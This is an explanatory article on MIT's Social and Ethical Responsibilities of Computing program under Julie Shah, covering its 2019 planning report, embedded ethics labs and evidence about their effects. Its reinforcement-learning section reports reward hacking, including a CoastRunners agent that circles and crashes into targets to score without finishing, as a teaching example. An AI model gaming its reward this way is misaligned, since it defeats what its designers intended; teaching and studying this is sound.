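# Julie Shah and MIT's Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing

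## Shah's post at MIT and the 2019 report behind it

Julie Shah is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designs machines that work beside people. From September 2019 to 31 August 2022, she was one of the first two associate deans for Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative that brings ethical and social questions into computing courses and research across MIT. She shared the post with David Kaiser, a historian of science and professor of physics. SERC is part of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which MIT launched in 2019 to coordinate computing research and teaching across its five schools.

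Shah came to lead SERC from an aerospace department rather than from computer science. She earned all her degrees at MIT, the first two in aeronautics and astronautics and the doctorate in autonomous systems. She then went to Boeing as a postdoctoral researcher and returned to MIT as a faculty member in 2011, according to Gallagher's *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics* (2024). Her laboratory, the Interactive Robotics Group, uses models of human cognition to build robot teammates for people. Its work has been used on assembly lines and in health care, transport and defence.

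She became head of that department on 1 May 2024, and her colleagues still thanked her as head in MIT AeroAstro's *Strategic Plan 2026* (2026). She has since left the post. MIT AeroAstro's *Faculty* page lists her only as H.N. Slater Professor and Olivier de Weck as interim head. Lila Sciences' profile *Julie Shah, PhD* lists her as the company's Chief Robotics Officer, but still gives her old MIT title.

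In their first year, Shah and Kaiser chaired a committee with MIT's general counsel, Mark DiVincenzo, on the legal, ethical and equity issues in running the campus during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2019–2020* (2020). The philosopher Caspar Hare and Georgia Perakis, an operations researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management, took over SERC on 1 September 2022, according to MIT News' *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities*. Hare stepped down in September 2025. Another philosopher, Brian Hedden, replaced him on 16 January 2026 and now runs SERC with Nikos Trichakis of the Sloan School, as the college announced in MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*.

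### The working group and its terms

Most of the ideas Shah worked with as associate dean date from the months before she took the post. In February 2019 five working groups began planning the new college. Shah chaired the one on social implications and responsibilities with Melissa Nobles, a political scientist who was then dean of MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. Its nineteen members included Kaiser, several computer scientists, the head of the philosophy section, two students, two people from the registrar's office and MIT's chaplain. Shah told Dizikes (2019), in *Researcher discusses social implications and responsibilities of computing*, that one subgroup took curriculum and the other took research and outside engagement. The members also consulted eighteen people elsewhere, most of them professors at universities that had already tried something similar.

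*Working Group on Social Implications and Responsibilities of Computing Final Report* (Shah and Nobles, 2019) is dated 5 August. MIT's provost released it ten days later with the reports of the other four groups, according to *College of Computing Task Force working group final reports available* in The Tech, the student newspaper.

The group's stated teaching goal was to form "habits of mind and action". It wanted students to routinely question the social effects of what they build, and to act on the answers when they design a system or argue about how to regulate one. Shah told Dizikes that she wanted students who could engineer policy solutions as easily as technical ones.

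Shah and Nobles divided the subject into ethics, societal implications and policy, because each has its own intellectual background, research methods and ways of teaching. They used privacy as an example to show how the three differ.

Ethics, in their usage, draws on moral philosophy to work out what a person, an organisation or a society ought to do. For privacy, that means asking when it is right to use someone's personal data, whether engineers should agree to work on a system that puts privacy at risk, and how the law should treat uses of data that endanger human dignity.

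Historians, sociologists, anthropologists, economists and political scientists study the societal implications of a technology, meaning its past and likely effects. On privacy, they ask how people will take part in society under different privacy rules, how markets will govern the use of personal data, and how a system's design changes what its users believe about their privacy and what they choose. Moral reasoning alone can't answer these questions, since an engineer can be certain that people should control their own data and still build a consent screen that nobody understands.

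In the privacy example, the two chairs gave every area but policy its own questions. For policy, they listed things the college could supply: systems that meet the needs of privacy policy, social science for legislators to draw on, and guidance for companies trying to meet the public's expectations. They expected lawmakers to look to the college's research, and engineers in turn to need new techniques for building systems that satisfy requirements written into law.

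A philosopher can teach the first set of questions, but the second needs people trained in quite different methods. That is presumably why the group usually wrote "embedded ethics/social science" rather than "embedded ethics", now the usual name for teaching ethical and social questions inside technical courses.

### The case for embedding, and what stood in its way

In May 2019 Shah described two options to Dizikes. Students could take a stand-alone class in ethics or a relevant social science, or they could encounter the material while learning to build the technology. By August the group had chosen the embedded model, which Shah and Nobles judged "far better" for the college's mission than a single stand-alone ethics class, whether required or optional.

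The group never set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts are in the report. If the goal is a habit, students need what the group called "continual opportunity" to reflect on their work, and one class provides that for only a semester. The group also wanted to engage every student in a substantive way. An optional class will mostly attract students who already care, while a required one reaches everybody but still teaches ethics separately from algorithms. MIT also had a precedent in its communication requirement, which teaches writing and speaking in subjects across the undergraduate curriculum rather than in one composition course.

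The two chairs argued from purpose. They cited no measurements of what students learn, or remember a year later, under either arrangement. Their preference was a well-informed judgement, made after they had looked at what other universities were doing. At Harvard, philosophy graduate students taught ethics modules inside many computer science classes. Stanford had a large class on computers, ethics and policy with teachers from several departments.

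The group wanted other ethics teaching alongside embedding, but it argued against relying on one class alone. MIT already had a programme that taught ethics for engineers to more than a tenth of its undergraduates, and the group's list of further possibilities included first-year "big-idea" classes, concentrations, certificates and more joint courses with law schools.

According to the 2019 report, some MIT professors were voluntarily adding ethical and social material to their computing courses, with no systematic support. The report said instructors "frequently feel, reasonably," that such questions compete with the content they are supposed to teach. A semester has a fixed number of hours, so a lecture on biased data displaces a lecture on something else. Instructors were also often out of touch with current research on the social effects of computing, so even a willing one might not know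 what to teach.

Faculty and students described peers and supervisors who regarded policy or ethics as "a distraction from the real work". The group recognised that a module in a lecture course does little to change such a supervisor's view. It pointed out that mentored research is a critical part of how almost all students learn, yet neither MIT's undergraduate research programme nor its classes put much weight on training students as ethical actors.

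The group also asked MIT to look at tenure-track incentives that discouraged this kind of work. An assistant professor who spends a summer writing ethics assignments has less to show a tenure committee than one who spends it writing a paper. The group also wanted MIT to give interdisciplinary faculty the same standing as others in promotion and in the approval of PhD students.

The chairs gave no counts, so we don't know how common any of these attitudes were. They were also asking for money and faculty posts, which gave them some reason to stress the obstacles. Still, they were reporting to MIT's leadership on their own colleagues, and it's hard to see why they would have invented the complaints.

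### Three ways to fail

Shah and Nobles also described three "possible unsuccessful futures".

In one, the college treats ethics as a service, supplied either by a unit outside the college or by a unit inside it with less prestige than the rest. Shah had already told Dizikes that she thought this would not work, because grappling with social issues takes collaboration between disciplines that have learned to speak the same language, whereas a service arrangement has one discipline train another's students.

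Another possibility was that the effort would produce a new field whose scholars would study the ethics of computing and publish for one another, but have no influence on how MIT teaches or does research. The last possibility was that nothing would change and ethical questions would stay at the edge of the college's work.

Avoiding one of the first two dangers can lead to the other. The obvious cure for low prestige is a strong unit with its own professors and building, but such a unit can become an academic silo. Sending its people into everyone else's courses is the obvious way to prevent that, but they can easily end up as visiting help. Harvard's arrangement, which the group cited as a current example of embedding, is rather close to the service model if the computer science professor leaves when the philosopher arrives. The group offered no formula for avoiding both dangers, but it said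 that successful efforts mostly begin with faculty and students and then win lasting support from departments. It also attached a long, unranked list of options for the college.

### What the college adopted in January 2020

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing made its choices in *Organizational Structure* (2020), a plan dated 30 January. Shah and Kaiser were already in post by then, and the organisation chart shows them reporting directly to the dean, Daniel Huttenlocher. The college placed their area under neither of the two deputy deans because it spanned research and teaching.

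The college decided to have two associate deans, one from engineering and one from the liberal arts, because too few people, its planners wrote, had a good understanding of both the technology and the social and ethical considerations. Having two deans also helps prevent the service arrangement that Shah had warned about, since neither discipline works for the other. Instead of two deans, the working group had suggested a looser role for well-respected senior faculty, as "ambassadors" who could deal with resistance in their own departments.

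The college agreed with the group about teaching. It expected to emphasise integrating ethics into existing classes, because separate ethics classes in some other fields had tended to become "check the box" exercises. Section 8 of the plan, which covers SERC, repeats the warning about cursory teaching. It also addresses the silo scenario by stating that SERC should not solely be a separate area of the college but should change education, research and practice across MIT.

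The table sets some of the group's options beside the college's decisions.

| Option in the 2019 report | Decision in the January 2020 plan |
|---|---|
| Support ethics and social science inside existing classes | Adopted: SERC would help develop modules and materials for courses, working with a new cross-departmental teaching programme |
| Collect case studies from many disciplines | Adopted as a pilot, with review by an editorial board |
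| Give researchers quick advice on the ethics of their proposals | Adopted in a softer form: a pilot "community of practice" with working groups, forums and peer consultation |
| Create concentrations and certificates | Left open as a possibility |
| Bring in outside scholars for residencies of a year or more | Moved to a proposed research centre with visiting fellows, which still needed substantial fundraising |
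| Require all undergraduate research projects to address ethical and social questions | Not adopted: undergraduate research would continue in its existing form |
| Have the college require a statement of likely impacts in research proposals and papers | Absent from the section on SERC |

The college adopted the voluntary options and passed over the compulsory ones. Under Section 8, SERC was to act as an advisor or consultant on research "rather than an enforcer". The planners contrasted it with institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects before it can start. There is a decent argument for that choice, since researchers bring their doubts to an advisor more readily than to a regulator, and a compulsory paragraph on social impact is the sort of thing people learn to write without thinking. The drawback is that a supervisor who considers ethics a distraction never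 has to consult SERC.

Another part of the plan partly addressed the incentives problem. The college had 25 new faculty positions to share with other departments, and for each one the college and the department would put the promotion and tenure process in writing at the start. This protects people who work between fields, though the positions were for all kinds of computing and not reserved for ethics. Hedden, the current co-associate dean, holds a position shared between philosophy and electrical engineering and computer science. Section 8 does not address tenure for professors in ordinary departments who take time to rewrite a course.

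SERC could not order such a rewrite either. Under the 2020 plan, departments kept their authority over classes and degrees, and the college had no direct role in them. Shah and Kaiser could offer an instructor material, colleagues from other fields and help with the writing, but the instructor decided whether to do the rewrite.

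## Ethics questions in MIT's introductory machine learning course

Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist who taught MIT's Introduction to Machine Learning, was among the instructors who accepted that help. Her course, then numbered 6.036 and now 6.390, gave SERC an unusually large audience. Shah said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that 600 students took it in spring 2021, nearly 15 per cent of MIT's undergraduates. MIT News later gave the number as "more than 500".

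Jacob Andreas, another computer scientist, started the work in fall 2019. A team then revised all twelve weekly labs for spring 2021. Three of its members were SERC Scholars, the students and postdocs whom SERC pays to help develop its teaching. Serena Booth was a graduate student in Shah's laboratory, Marion Boulicault was a graduate student in philosophy, and Rodrigo Ochigame was training in MIT's programme in history, anthropology, and science, technology and society. They worked closely with a teaching assistant, Dheekshita Kumar, whom MIT News called instrumental in developing the material.

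MIT News did not say who wrote what, but the mix of fields roughly matches the division in the 2019 report. A philosopher can refine a question about what a lender ought to do, while a historian or anthropologist is more likely to know how lenders have behaved. Booth and Kumar presumably knew best where such a question would fit in a week on, say, loss functions. The team also helped the other teaching assistants prepare to lead discussions of race, gender and surveillance.

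Booth described the audience as 500 people "who are not there to learn about ethics", so her team tied each social question closely to that week's technique. Students work in pairs, though they worked in groups of up to three when the labs met in online breakout rooms. They solve the technical problems, discuss the ethical question and then explain their answers to a member of staff in a conversation called a check-off. Software marks some of the technical answers immediately, but the ethical questions have no answer key, so staff assess them only in the check-off. Every lab includes one, so even students who would never choose an ethics class have to talk about the ethical question.

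MIT first published four of the labs on OpenCourseWare, its free archive of teaching materials, while a new team of scholars revised the other eight with feedback from instructors and students. *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning* (Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues, 2026) lists seven labs, four under fall 2021 and three under fall 2022.

### Two definitions of a fair loan

The course's first lab introduces a fictional mortgage lender that wants a model to screen applications. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Separators* (2021), students decide which facts about an applicant the model should use. Salary is an obvious candidate, but women, immigrants and minorities have historically earned less, so a model that uses salary may reproduce that disparity in its decisions. Students also discuss whether to include race or gender, and what changes when a model replaces a human reader.

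Students return to the lender a week later in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Features; Train / Test* (2021). The archive lists it under fall 2021, but its pages are headed "Spring 2021". The technical subject is how to turn cars, Amazon reviews of food products and handwritten digits into numbers that an algorithm can use. Students then look at the lender's past decisions. Women made 30 per cent of the applications and received 10 per cent of the approvals, even though the people reading the applications could not see the applicants' gender.

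The lender considers a model fair if it ignores gender and race, a definition known as "group unaware". An advocacy group prefers "demographic parity", which requires each group's share of approvals to equal its share of applications. Students have to weigh the two definitions and work out how they would implement and test each.

If 1,000 people apply and the lender approves 200, the lab's percentages mean that 20 of the 300 women who apply get a loan (about 7 per cent), compared with 180 of the 700 men (about 26 per cent). This is fair under the lender's definition, because nobody looked at gender. Under parity, 60 women and 140 men would have to get loans, a success rate of 20 per cent in each group.

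The definitions also conflict in practice. Deleting the gender field satisfies the lender's definition, but without that field nobody can check for parity. An engineer who wants parity will probably have to set different cut-offs for women and men, which the lender's definition forbids.

Neither definition depends on who would repay. Suppose that 30 of the women and 270 of the men would repay, and that the lender approved only people in this group. It then approved two thirds of the reliable applicants of each sex, and parity would force it to lend to at least 30 women who default. If instead half of each sex would repay, or 150 women and 350 men, the lender approved 13 per cent of the reliable women and 51 per cent of the reliable men. The approval figures are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether the lender was unfair. Even the repayment figures wouldn't be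 enough if women default more often because employers underpay them.

This is a good exercise for a machine learning class because students can see that "make the model fair" has to be made more specific before anyone can program it. The team also told them that fairness isn't strictly a matter of statistics, and linked to critics who think formal definitions overlook deeper injustice. But the questions leave out lending law and how mortgage decisions are really made. The working group had wanted policy and social science as well as ethics, but in this lab those two subjects appear mostly as links for students who finish early.

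### Rewards and what an agent learns from them

By fall 2022 Shah had left the post, and the part of the course on reinforcement learning also used the team's approach. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves between situations, or states, by taking actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The designer chooses the reward and hopes that an agent with a high total will also behave well.

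Students first saw how an agent can earn rewards without doing what its designers intended in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2022). In one example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI rewarded an agent for its score. The agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players by repeatedly crashing into targets, without making progress towards the finish.

Another example is a simplified reward from Carla, a driving simulator. A car earns 1 point for every metre of progress, and gains or loses 0.05 points for every kilometre per hour it speeds up or slows down. It loses 0.00002 points for a crash, as much as it earns by moving 0.02 millimetres. It also loses 2.5 points when it goes from 50 kilometres per hour to a halt, whether it brakes at a red light or hits a wall. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a car that drives 100 metres and crashes finishes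 about 100 points ahead of one that never moves. A safe trip covers more distance and scores higher still, so the reward seems sensible unless one compares the two failures, crashing and not moving.

The course staff used the term "Value Alignment Problem" for the gap between what a reward encodes and what people prefer. They returned to it a week later in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reinforcement Learning* (2022), after an exercise on Q-learning.

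A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then acts as well as possible. In Q-learning the agent does not know in advance where actions lead or what they pay, so it keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2022), the lecture notes for the course, gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

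Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The last term is the best estimate for that next state. The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves from its old estimate towards the new evidence, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. In the lab α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so each new estimate is the average of the old one and the sum of the reward and the best estimate for the next state.

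The exercise has four states. From the start, s0, action b leads to s1 and action c leads to the goal, s2. Either action returns the agent from s1 to s0, and either action takes it from s2 to s3, where it stays. Every estimate begins at 0. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, picks b in a tie, and returns to s0 every ten steps. Students must predict what it does on its first, second and hundredth visits to s0 under two different rewards.

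Under the first reward function, the agent gets 1 for acting in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. At s0 both estimates are 0, so it takes b. The new estimate for b is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0), which is still 0. The same thing happens in s1, and the agent returns to s0 with its table unchanged. It therefore takes b every time it returns to s0 and never reaches the goal, which is one step away.

The alternative is to subtract 1 point for every step until the agent reaches the goal. The agent again breaks the opening tie by choosing b, but now the estimate for b drops to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = −0.5. The estimate for c is still 0, so the agent tries c on the second visit and reaches the goal. The table shows how the two estimates at s0 change.

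| Visit to s0 | Estimate for b | Estimate for c | Action taken | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | b (tie) | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | c | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | b (tie) | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −0.5 | c | −0.75 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | b (tie) | −1.125 |
| 6 | −1.125 | −0.75 | c | −0.875 |
| 7 | −1.125 | −0.875 | c | −0.9375 |

The drop on the fifth visit is larger because the agent has now tried both actions in s1 and found a penalty there too. From the sixth visit on, it always takes c. Its estimate for c gradually approaches the true value of −1 and never falls to −1.125. The true value of b is −3, since a detour through s1 takes three steps, but the agent stops taking b long before its estimate gets that low.

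The difference arises because an estimate of 0 is optimistic when every step carries a penalty, so an action the agent hasn't tried looks better than one it has. If most steps give no reward, an untried action looks no better than a useless one.

The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the true values only if the agent keeps trying every action. Shen (2026) still taught this in April 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for the same course. If the agent acted at random on one visit in ten, it would try c about once in twenty visits. Trying c once would not be enough, because the agent updates its estimate for c before it collects the reward at s2. Its estimate at s0 would reflect that reward only after it tried c a second time.

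### Which values, and whose

The lab's next question, on value alignment, is whether an agent must share a person's values if it learned from a reward that reflects them. Students who have worked through the arithmetic already have a counterexample. Someone who wants the agent to reach the goal could reasonably use either reward, because both give more to an agent that reaches it than to one that never does. Yet with the reward only at the goal, the agent moves back and forth between s0 and s1 forever.

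Students next consider what "a person's values" refers to, using the example of a viewer who aspires to watch more good films. The viewer searches for Oscar winners but means Cannes winners, and often watches reality television instead. Netflix, meanwhile, may believe that documentaries would be best for the viewer. Students have to decide whether the recommendations should follow the viewer's instructions, intentions, behaviour or best interests.

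The staff linked to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind, but mislabeled it "Goal Misgeneralization", the name of a different problem. Gabriel saw difficulties with all four options. An agent that follows instructions too literally recreates the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An agent that follows intentions would need to understand language and culture well enough to tell that "Oscar" meant something closer to "Cannes". People can also intend foolish or cruel things.

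Behaviour is the easiest thing to collect, but it is hard to interpret. Gabriel pointed out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Someone who watches reality television may love it, be too tired for anything else, or just click on whatever appears at the top of the screen. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour, known as "revealed preferences", are not enough for alignment.

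Gabriel was more sympathetic to best interests, because people broadly agree that health, shelter and education are good for them. But that agreement doesn't extend to documentaries, and in the lab's example a company decides what is good for its customer. Gabriel's own objection was that an act, such as theft, can be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

The lab omits two of Gabriel's six options. One is what a person would want if rational and well informed, which might best describe someone who aspires to better films but still wouldn't rule out harmful wishes. The other, which Gabriel favoured, is alignment with moral values or principles. A principle can combine the other options, for example by letting people direct an AI system as they like unless they would harm someone else. Students who see only four options may think they have to pick one. However, *What are human values,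 and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else.

The lab's earlier questions assume a single person. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to do the same. The last question drops that assumption by describing a self-driving car that can save either a child or an elderly person, where people from different cultures may disagree about which it should save. Students have to propose a reward function or an agent and give its pros and cons. The staff told them there was no correct answer.

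Averaging everyone's rewards, though a natural proposal, can leave the minority's view with no effect on what an agent does. If 60 per cent of people give 1 point for saving the child and 0 for saving the elderly person, and the other 40 per cent do the reverse, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that maximises reward will then save the child every time, rather than six times in ten.

Another option is to give each country its own setting. Gabriel accepted that local principles of justice could guide AI up to a point, but warned that some societies endorse oppressive practices, that moral differences between groups have long caused conflict, and that advanced AI may be hard to divide along borders. He looked instead for fair ways to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept. Human rights have wide support across cultures, but they are mostly prohibitions, and they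 don't settle what the car should do when both people have the same right to life. Gabriel also considered the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thought they would probably agree that AI should be safe. For the car, that suggests putting more effort into avoiding the dilemma than into resolving it.

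A pair of students at the end of a lab won't get through much of this. The instructions advise them not to spend too long on any question, and Gabriel's paper is only linked, so many will answer without reading an argument for any of the options. They can still learn that a reward function contains a decision about what matters, and that a plausible choice can go wrong in ways they can calculate. They are less likely to reach Gabriel's question of who has the right to choose the principles. The exercise puts the student in the position of the designer, and a designer at a real company may have little say in that choice.

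The lab's use of a film recommender also dates it to the months before chatbots became the obvious example. Stanford students now compare similar targets for chatbots built on large language models, including moral rightness, according to Stanford Embedded Ethics' *Reinforcement Learning*.

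## Faculty groups, case studies and the evidence of their effects

Professors normally wrote SERC's material themselves, in what SERC called an Action Group, but the machine learning labs were an exception. Shah told MIT News that her team had adapted its process because the course was so large and the time so short.

Each semester, Shah and Kaiser invited about a dozen faculty members from across MIT's five schools to join a group and write new teaching material. They looked for people likely to work well together, and over the term the members split into subgroups of two or three based on a shared interest. The material could be as small as a new question for an existing assignment. Kaiser said in MIT News' *David Kaiser and Julie Shah on social and ethical responsibilities of computing* that the model came from workshops at MIT's Teaching and Learning Laboratory. By summer 2021 there had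 been five groups in three areas: active learning projects; AI and public policy; and computing, data and anti-racism.

Every member took something back to their own course, so a political scientist who helped a computer scientist with an assignment would also leave with something for a political science class. Shah called this a "two-way street", in contrast to the service arrangement that the 2019 report had warned about. She thought the relationships mattered more than the materials. The method is also practical, since a professor who has helped write an exercise can probably teach it again without the co-author. But people who accept such an invitation are already willing, so the groups had no obvious way to reach a colleague who thought ethics was a distraction.

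The results went well beyond computer science. For a course on natural language processing, Jacob Andreas worked with Catherine D'Ignazio, who studies data and cities, and Harini Suresh on an assignment about datasets. Students examine who made a dataset, how it was made and what it should not be used for, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Computing and Practice* (2026). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Law and Policy* (2026) includes a simulated cyber crisis for a political science course, in which students spend two 80-minute classes applying what they have learned about the law of armed conflict and how governments make security policy.

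### Ethical decisions in software design

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, was one of the professors who used material from an Action Group in a course. His course, Software Studio, teaches students to design and build web applications. In *Making Ethical Decisions in Software Design*, a February 2022 podcast episode from MIT OpenCourseWare, he said he turned to SERC because "I didn't know how to do this myself." Serena Booth, who also worked on the machine learning labs, joined him as a teaching assistant.

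They used the Ethics Protocol, a procedure by the philosophers Milo Phillips-Brown and Abby Everett Jaques. It is meant to help engineers notice "value-laden decision points", where a design choice favours some people or values over others. Students examine each choice through three lenses. Outcomes are its consequences. Process is how the designers treat the people affected, including whether those people consent or have a say. Structure is how the outcomes and treatment are distributed, and Booth said "justice" might be a better name for it.

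A lecture for the course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, applies the protocol to a contact-tracing app for Covid-19. The first decisions look technical, such as whether the app should always be on or only in places such as restaurants, and whether it should use Bluetooth, GPS or neither. Students then imagine possible futures. In one, the country has no cases within two months, and the government stops collecting data but keeps the app in case of another pandemic.

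That future is a great success if judged by outcomes. A student thinking about process might ask whether people who installed the app for one emergency had agreed to keep it for the next. A student thinking about structure might notice that an app protects people with suitable phones better than people without them. Both objections bear on how to build the app, though neither shows that the government should have done without it.

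The protocol also widens the list of people a designer has to consider. Software designers usually define a product's stakeholders as the people who make or use it, which for Uber means drivers and passengers. Booth added the taxi drivers who lose business to Uber.

Students started with short reflections on their individual assignments. One assignment was to build Fritter, an imitation of Twitter. Jackson was surprised by how many social questions arose just from deciding which posts to show and in what order. Later, teams designed a larger project of their own using the same lenses. The ethical analysis counted towards their grade, and Booth thought this was partly why students took it seriously.

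Both teachers acknowledged the limits. Booth said that student software is rarely used outside the classroom, so the decisions students make in writing it have few real consequences. Jackson still felt overwhelmed by the amount of technical material he had to cover, and instructors had described the same competition for time in 2019.

Shah and Kaiser also worked with the two philosophers on an online tool that would take research groups through similar questions and end with an ethical impact report. The tool was in testing and "coming soon" when Kaiser presented it in November 2021, in *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)*.

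### The case studies

Instructors who had not joined an Action Group could use SERC's case studies instead. Shah and Kaiser launched the series in February 2021 with four cases. They commissioned each case from scholars who research its subject, at MIT or elsewhere, and kept it to about 4,000 words so that a class could read it in a week. The cases are free to read and reuse.

*Fostering ethical thinking in computing* (Park, 2021) reports that the two editors recruited a board of 55 faculty members and senior researchers from 19 parts of MIT. They collected four to six reviews of each case, half from people in computing and data science and half from the humanities, arts and social sciences. Undergraduate volunteers then checked whether students in different fields could follow each case. This is extensive reviewing for short teaching material, and it gives instructors some assurance that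 the technology and the history are both right, though not that students learn from the cases. Kaiser remained editor after he and Shah stepped down as associate deans.

In *The Case of the Nosy Neighbors*, from the first issue, the student plays a senior employee responsible for ethics at a fictional neighbourhood social media company. Gunawan and Hartzog (2021) took inspiration from real companies: Nextdoor, which runs a social network for neighbours; Amazon, which sells the Ring doorbell camera; and Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the public web to build a face-search service for the police. The subjects include facial recognition, the mass collection of public data and the use of technology to enforce local norms.

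The student has to decide how such a company should build its products and deal with the police when people's interests conflict. Users may want to know who is taking parcels from their porch. The company wants more users, and footage that helps the police could help attract them. Police officers want evidence quickly. The person in the footage may be a thief, a courier or a neighbour's guest, and may never have agreed to the company's terms.

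Suppose the company is considering a feature that matches faces in users' videos with photographs from the web. Kaiser's slides cite a 2019 test of 189 face recognition algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency. False matches were about two to five times as common for women as for men, and roughly a hundred times as common for people from some regions as for others, with the highest rates for people from Africa and East Asia. If the feature had the same error pattern, some innocent visitors would be far more likely than others to have the police called on them.

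Waiting for a more accurate algorithm would solve only part of the problem. Even a perfect system would let residents identify everyone who walks down the street, and it would be more useful to a neighbour with a grudge. The student could instead refuse the feature, restrict it to cases with a warrant, or let users share footage without identifying anyone. Each of these options has a drawback for the company, which is why Gunawan and Hartzog tell students to pay attention to corporate incentives as well as the values in a design.

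Most graduates can't expect a role this senior, but junior employees sometimes have more influence than they imagine. Booth recalled that a few weeks into her first job, at Google, her team let her decide whether the search page for dinosaurs should include the pterodactyl, which is not a dinosaur. She decided and moved on, but the experience made her think about how much control she had over what people believe.

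### What MIT counted

Students could also join SERC directly as SERC Scholars. The programme began in 2021 and paid them for research and outreach as well as teaching. In Shah's last year as associate dean, sixty people took part.

When Shah and Kaiser left, MIT News reported that they had worked with about 80 faculty members over three years. In the previous year, more than 2,100 students had taken courses with new SERC content, about 500 of them through the humanities, management and architecture schools. These are respectable numbers for a programme that had operated during a pandemic for much of its existence and could not require anyone to change a course.

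These figures measure exposure. A student who heard one lecture on privacy counts the same as one who discussed a new ethical question every week, and the total doesn't show what either learned or did later. One course may also account for much of the total. If the year included spring 2021, at least 500 of the 2,100 students came from Introduction to Machine Learning.

MIT could have learned more from a questionnaire in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Software Studio*, in which students rate sixteen statements from 1 to 7, such as "Software is apolitical" and "Values do not affect the software design process." They also rate their ability to identify the ethical implications of a design and, for comparison, their ability to build a complete application. MIT does not appear to have published any answers, or any other evaluation of SERC's embedded material. Even good results would have been hard to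 interpret, because students who have just finished the course know whether their instructors think software is apolitical.

The closest thing to an evaluation at MIT is a report on a separate summer course, Experiential Ethics, in which small groups discuss ethical problems from their own jobs and research. A SERC postdoc helped to lead the course in 2024. Rothman and Pavel (2024), in *Experiential Ethics 2024*, reported that 46 students finished and 18 answered the final survey. Of those 18, 89 per cent said that their knowledge of ethics and ability to engage with it had increased. At midterm, 77 per cent of respondents felt that the course had helped them at least moderately to evaluate ethical questions, compared with 71 per cent at the end, but with so few replies one student's answer accounts for nearly all of that drop. There was no comparison group, and two of the course's leaders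 wrote the report. Some MIT programmes required the shorter version of the course, but the longer one was optional, so its students may differ from those embedding is meant to reach, who wouldn't choose to study ethics.

### Evidence from other universities

Better evidence exists elsewhere, though most of it concerns what students say about themselves. Harvard surveyed students after each ethics session in the pilot of its embedded programme. In every course more than 80 per cent found the sessions interesting, according to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), and in all but two classes more than 80 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. Faculty members said the sessions were only a modest burden. This is useful because instructors often worry that students will resent the intrusion, but students who enjoy a session may not remember what it taught.

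Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied students' confidence in dealing with ethical questions over more than one semester, comparing courses with one ethics module to courses with several. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), their 2023 results showed that the benefit of a first module was reproducible, but additional modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Confidence scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level when students took another module in a later course.

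If the same pattern holds at MIT, twelve weekly labs may raise students' confidence little more than one or two would, and the effect will fade unless later courses take up the subject again. That would favour spreading SERC's effort over many courses. Kaiser had this in mind when he described a "fractal" curriculum, with SERC material at every level, so that students could not escape it. However, confidence is a doubtful measure of success. Jackson wanted to persuade students that their preconceptions were too simple, and a student who had learned this might reasonably feel less sure of the answers.

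A smaller study offers limited evidence on the "action" half of the 2019 report's "habits of mind and action". *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (2024) covers a pilot class of 45 students, who rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 after each project. Average ratings were 77 to 82 for understanding computing in its social context, but only 62 to 66 for personal relevance and responsibility. Students seem to have found it easier to see that software affects society than to see those effects as their own concern. This was only one class, though, and the students may have felt some pressure to please the instructor even in an anonymous survey.

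The most troubling result comes from a larger survey, in which people who had completed a computing ethics course had stronger "techno-solutionist" beliefs, meaning they were more inclined to think technology can fix social problems. They also scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and agency. Padiyath, Guzdial and colleagues (2025) reported these findings in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, which tested a questionnaire on two samples of computing students and professionals, of 474 and 464 people.

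It isn't clear that the courses caused either difference, since people who are optimistic about technology may be more likely to choose an ethics course. But teaching could plausibly have this effect. A student who spends an afternoon replacing one definition of fairness with another may conclude that discrimination in lending is a problem of choosing the right formula. The machine learning team told students that fairness is not strictly statistical, which should help, but MIT would have to test its own students to know whether it does.

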